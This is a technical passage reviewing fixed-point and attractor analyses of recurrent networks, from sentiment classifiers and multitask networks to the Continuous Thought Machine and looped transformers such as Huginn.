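Fits to partial recordings are not always misleading. When the full network had symmetric weights, the fit did not overestimate the network's slowest time constant and could identify a true line attractor. In nonlinear low-rank networks, however, the fitted models could have additional stable fixed points and limit cycles. Valente and colleagues found that rank-1 fits worked well even with 1% of a network's units, but they measured how well the fits reproduced activity. The chain example shows that a fit can reproduce activity well and still have the wrong mechanism.

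Recording more neurons makes reconstructions more reliable, as does knowing the wiring. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that reconstructions from extremely few neurons can vary widely even when the equations are known. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish in which one group of neurons drives another. An unrestricted model largely missed this connection and relied on false recurrent activity in the second group. When the researchers specified which connections could exist, but not their strengths, the model recovered the pattern of signs and strengths. It also relaxed after a strong disturbance, as the simulation did, while the unrestricted model oscillated.

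*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) raises a similar problem for a single neuron. Models fitted to the neuron's current and voltage were more consistent with one another when they included additional current branches, but this consistency did not establish that they had recovered the neuron's dynamics.

### From the flow to the units that produce it

An account can correctly predict how the hidden state moves without identifying the units and weights that cause this motion. Torre and colleagues then found these units and weights in a 150-unit network that switched between two outputs. Two groups of three units were silent in the slow regions and became active as the state left them. The units in each group excited one another and inhibited the other group. Two larger populations, about 70 units in total, accumulated the input noise and drove these groups.

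Silencing the small groups, or removing the noise that reached them through the larger populations, trapped activity in its current slow region. Doubling the influence of either the groups or the noise made the state overshoot the opposite region. The same manipulations on units outside the larger populations left switching intact. These results link movement between regions to specific units and weights, which a list of fixed points does not identify.

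An account can also be correct for ordinary trials but miss attractors elsewhere in state space. To look for them, researchers can start the network from random states over a wider region and let it run. If 1,000 independent starts all end at known attractors, researchers can be 95% confident that the basins of any others occupy less than about 0.3% of the sampled region. That figure applies only to the input used in the runs, and a pulse may still push the state outside the region.

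## Applying the method to larger recurrent models

A researcher analyzing a flip-flop network already knows that it must have eight memories. Larger models often have thousands of units, and their tasks are less clearly defined. Two earlier studies showed that fixed points could explain networks beyond the simplest tasks, the first using networks that processed text and the second using networks that each performed fifteen tasks.

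### Sentiment as a position on a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained networks to read a review word by word and classify it as positive or negative. A network's hidden state moved one way after words such as "amazing" and the opposite way after words such as "horrible". The researchers suspected a line attractor, the mechanism that integration networks use to keep a running total.

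With the input off, the state almost stopped changing within a few steps. For each architecture, a search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a single curve that pointed in the direction of the readout weights. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, activity along the slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words, while the average review had about 175 words. A word at the start of an average review therefore keeps about 84% of its effect along that direction until the end. Along the next two directions, which had time constants of around 100 words, it keeps only 17%.

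Linearization also explained how words move the state along the line. A word x displaces the state by approximately J_in x, where J_in contains the derivatives of the next state with respect to the input. As in the switching linear model, the left eigenvector l of the slowest direction determines how much of this displacement lasts. The product lᵀ J_in x was near zero for neutral words and had opposite signs for positive and negative ones. The lasting displacement is in the direction of the matching right eigenvector, which pointed along the line.

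The linear approximation had an error of about 10% per step, and these errors accumulated. A network that used only the linearization classified reviews much worse than the original. But a linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse, so the poor performance came from the approximation rather than from a limitation of linear models. A plain network trained on Yelp reviews was an exception to the general pattern because it had an unstable oscillation.

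A running total ignores word order, so it cannot explain how a network might handle "not bad". The researchers suspected a further mechanism for negation, because the gated networks outperformed a model that only counts words. The advantage was clear only on Yelp, where the gated networks reached 95.0 to 95.8% accuracy and the word-counting model 93.4%. On IMDB film reviews the word-counting model did best, and on the third dataset the best network led by only half a percentage point. On those two datasets, the line may explain nearly everything the networks had learned.

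### Fifteen tasks in one network

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained single networks on 15 related tasks. In two of these tasks, the network received a direction on a circle and, after a delay, had to respond in the same direction (MemoryPro) or the opposite direction (MemoryAnti). A constant rule input specified the task, and the other inputs changed only between periods of the trial, such as stimulus, memory and response, so each period had its own fixed points. According to *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, fixed-point analysis works on such networks because their inputs change in steps.

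To find out whether two tasks or periods used the same attractor, Driscoll and colleagues changed the input gradually from one to the other:

(1 − α)u₁ + αu₂

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and searched for fixed points at each step. They counted an attractor as shared if it moved smoothly over the whole range. During the memory period, the network stored the direction on a ring of fixed points that did not affect the readout. When the response period began, the same ring rotated so that the position on it determined the output. MemoryPro and MemoryAnti used the same ring, and the rule input changed where the state arrived on the ring. For two less similar tasks, the relevant fixed point jumped partway through the interpolation, so the network did not appear to share it.

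Small multi-task networks also share attractors, but a shortage of units does not explain the sharing here, because networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, shared their attractors too. Driscoll and colleagues then silenced a group of units associated with delayed responses. This impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. In the two memory tasks, the fixed points changed markedly during the response period but not during the stimulus.

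The interpolation is weaker evidence than the silencing, because the intermediate inputs never occur in the tasks. Driscoll and colleagues also acknowledge that another path between the same two inputs might connect fixed points that their path did not.

### More classes than attractors

With two classes, a network can store its evidence on a line. Earlier work on text classification suggested that N classes need N − 1 dimensions. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo tested this on SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant requests with seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The predicted number of dimensions was six, but four or five often accounted for 95% of the variance.

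The final hidden states formed seven clear clusters, one for each intent. The researchers then searched for fixed points with zero input, starting from more than 25,000 recorded states:

| Network | Attractors | Saddles with one unstable direction | Other saddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Plain, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

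None of the networks had a separate attractor for each of the seven intents. The task did not require this, because the readout uses the state immediately after the last word. If the network kept running with zero input, some of the seven clusters would have to end at the same attractor, so the network cannot be storing its seven answers in the attractors. The list of fixed points for the 10-unit GRU may be wrong, since it contains 12 points and the total should normally be odd, as with the flip-flop. The search probably missed a point or counted a slow point as fixed.

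The second dataset, ATIS, contains questions about flights, and about 74% of its sentences have the same intent. A network trained on it was 93.7% accurate overall but never correctly identified questions about meals, which had only six training examples. The final states for most rare intents merged into one region. Flight-number questions, by contrast, formed a fairly distinct cluster, but the readout weights pointed in the wrong direction, so the network recognised only two of the eight test examples. A search for fixed points would not reveal this fault, because the readout has no effect on the hidden state.

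### A fixed point that moves

The Continuous Thought Machine (2025) is a recurrent network that processes one image over a fixed number of steps, called ticks. At each tick it selects image features, combines them with the activity of its neurons and updates a memory of how strongly pairs of neurons have been active together. The network computes its answer from this memory. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) analyses a version with 4,096 neurons and 50 ticks, trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet dataset.

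The memory changes at every tick, so there is no single map to search for fixed points. Hannagan froze the image features, the memory and the neurons' recent history at a chosen tick, then applied the update repeatedly. The activity settled to a fixed point for 3,055 of 3,072 combinations of image and tick. At these fixed points, the spectral radius (the largest modulus among the Jacobian's eigenvalues) had a median of 0.15 and a maximum of 0.95.

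Repeated updating finds only attractors, so any fixed point it found was almost guaranteed to have a spectral radius below 1. The restarts are more informative. Hannagan ran the frozen maps 3,456 times from random states and from other images' states, and every run reached the same fixed point that the map reaches from the network's own state. Each frozen map therefore probably has only one attractor, unlike a flip-flop, which stores different answers in different basins.

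An untrained model also had attracting fixed points, with a median spectral radius of 0.05, so attraction is not evidence of learned computation here. In a closer control, which combined trained image features with an untrained recurrent part, the median was 0.24, so training appears to weaken or strengthen the attraction depending on the comparison. Training had a clearer effect on temporary growth. The trained map stretched displacements in its most sensitive direction by a median factor of 3.2 in one tick, while the untrained map shrank them in every direction.

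The fixed point moves as the memory changes, and the hidden state follows one tick behind. On average, the state was 5.9 units from the previous tick's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one. Strong attraction is enough to produce this lag. Suppose a target moves one unit per tick, and each update leaves the state at 15% of its previous distance from the target. Eventually, the state is 0.18 units from the previous target and 1.18 from the new one after each update. The ratio is 6.7, close to the measured 7. An untrained model should show a similar lag if its memory moves the fixed point far enough, so the lag is not evidence of what the network has learned.

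About 77% of the fixed point's squared motion per tick was common to all images. The fixed point's displacement from this shared path carried information about the image. A simple classifier identified the correct class out of 50 from the first tick's fixed point with 82% accuracy.

Hannagan also tested how the network uses the path. When the state was held still after tick 4 while the memory kept accumulating, the network became more certain, but its accuracy fell from 73% to 28%. When the memory received the normal states in random order, accuracy was still 72%. The answer therefore depends on which states the network has visited, but hardly on their order. The frozen maps show where activity goes next, but they omit the accumulation that produces the answer. The analysis covers one trained ImageNet model in detail. Two smaller 128-neuron models also had attracting fixed points but usually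 lacked the temporary growth.

### Transformers that repeat one block

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. A looped or recurrent-depth transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Each pass through the block is one step of a dynamical system.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) introduced Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Its training objective did not require fixed points, but the hidden state converged to one for many tokens. For others, it circled or drifted steadily in one direction in the principal-component plots. The same patterns appeared with different random starting states, so the circles are probably not the phantom oscillations that PCA can produce from random drift. The paper suggests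 that the steady drift could count passes through the looped block, but it does not test this.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four models for 128 passes on school mathematics problems. Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. In the models that settled, every layer in the repeated block reached its own fixed point. A plot of all the layers therefore shows a closed loop, even though the block as a whole is at a fixed point rather than in a limit cycle. For example, if the block consists of layers A and B, and x = B(A(x)), activity alternates between x and A(x), but each complete pass returns it to x.

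Blayney and colleagues found circling and drifting in Huginn on only about 0.02% of tokens without introductory instructions and on 0.14% with a long description of the model's character. They chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the exact figures depend on them. Their test counts a token as settled if at least 90% of its states have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the final state. A state that keeps circling within about 18 degrees of its final direction would count as settled, so small oscillations may be more common than these figures suggest.

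Models also differ in whether their updates shrink over repeated passes. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) found that the relative size of Huginn's updates fell from 0.92 to 0.019, while updates in Sona, another looped model, did not shrink. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (2025) studied a model with several separately looped blocks. Within each block, the steps usually became small within five to ten passes, and successive steps differed in direction by roughly 50 to 60 degrees. A shrinking spiral around a stable fixed point would produce this pattern, but the angles alone do not establish that there is one.

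As with the Continuous Thought Machine, the architecture can cause convergence before any training. Blayney and colleagues tested randomly initialised models and found that most settled if the block received the original input on every pass, while all were unstable if it did not. Models with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers, which rescale activity, were unstable in both cases. Huginn receives its input on every pass, so its convergence alone does not show that it has learned to converge.

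The training procedure also affects how well a model handles extra passes. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models with five passes and then ran them for 64. The extra passes raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by over 25% when backpropagation had covered all five training passes, but by at most 2% when it had covered only the last two. Huginn was also trained with truncated backpropagation, which may have encouraged convergence without an explicit term for it.

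To test whether stability helps, Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number, ρ, controlled how much of the state carried over from one pass to the next. Training used at most 16 passes. With ρ at 0.25, prediction quality stayed steady over many more passes, but with ρ at 1, the activity kept growing and predictions got worse. Convergence therefore keeps extra passes from harming predictions, but it does not necessarily mean that those passes improve predictions. In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, halving Huginn's number of passes barely affected its predictions.

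### Models that engineers design to converge

Results from models with built-in convergence are not evidence about what ordinary training produces. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, built a looped transformer that stops when its state stops changing. On some inputs it circled near a fixed point instead, so they made it move only a fraction η of the way to each new state. This leaves the fixed points where they were but changes each eigenvalue λ of the update to

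1 − η + ηλ

In the two-unit rotator with a 60-degree turn, for example, setting η to 0.5 would lower the modulus of the eigenvalues from 1.2 to 0.95, so activity would spiral inwards instead of outwards.

*Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) also proposes a design meant to behave better at different numbers of passes, but it compares this design with a standard looped transformer. When trained with eight passes and run for more, the standard model moved past its usual endpoint instead of settling there. This is a useful observation about an ordinary model. The proposed design had a more stable endpoint, but it was designed to have one.

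### Why larger models are harder to analyse

The first obstacle is input that changes at every step. Consider a unit that follows

h → tanh(0.5h + x)

The network's only fixed point is about 0.90 when x is held at 1, and about −0.90 when x is held at −1. If x alternates between the two, the activity alternates between about 0.60 and −0.60. It never gets close to either fixed point, or to the one at 0 that a search with zero input would find. The sentiment researchers repeated their analysis with the average word as input and got the same results, but that average was almost zero. Looped transformers partly avoid this difficulty, because the text can stay constant while the block repeats.

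The problem is greater in ordinary transformers. Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that they have only about 6 to 100 layers, each with different weights, so long-run concepts such as attractors do not apply directly. When such a model generates text, its state is the whole text so far, which grows with every token and so can never return to an earlier value.

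A second obstacle is the size of the Jacobian, which has almost 17 million entries for the 4,096-neuron Continuous Thought Machine. Hannagan computed it in full for only 60 combinations of image and tick, and for the rest used an iterative method to estimate the spectral radius and the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches any direction. Testing random directions would have been misleading because they shrank to about 7% of their length on average, while the most sensitive direction grew about threefold.

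In a looped transformer, the hidden state includes a vector for every token in the text. With 512 numbers per token and 1,024 tokens, it has more than half a million dimensions. Language models usually let a token depend only on itself and earlier tokens, which simplifies the calculation because the eigenvalues of the full Jacobian are then those of the separate 512-by-512 blocks for each token. But these eigenvalues leave out the influence of one token on the next, which can amplify a disturbance along the text just as a chain of units can.

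A larger model may also contain many mechanisms at once. At each input, the 15-task networks had between several and hundreds of fixed points that belonged to other parts of the computation, so Driscoll and colleagues had to select one, usually the unstable point nearest to the end of the trajectory. They knew which tasks the network performed and when each period began, but nobody has a comparable list of tasks and periods for a language model.

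The lack of a list also makes it hard to check an explanation. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) got around this by using prompts with known intermediate answers, such as one about the capital of the country famous for sushi. "Tokyo" became readable from Huginn's state by the second or third pass and stayed readable through all 16. Ouro lost such intermediate content at the end of each loop and recomputed it in the next. Even in Huginn, the block regenerated the content from the input on every pass, so its persistence does not mean that an attractor stored it. If removing the input partway through made "Tokyo" fade, that would show that the input had been sustaining it.
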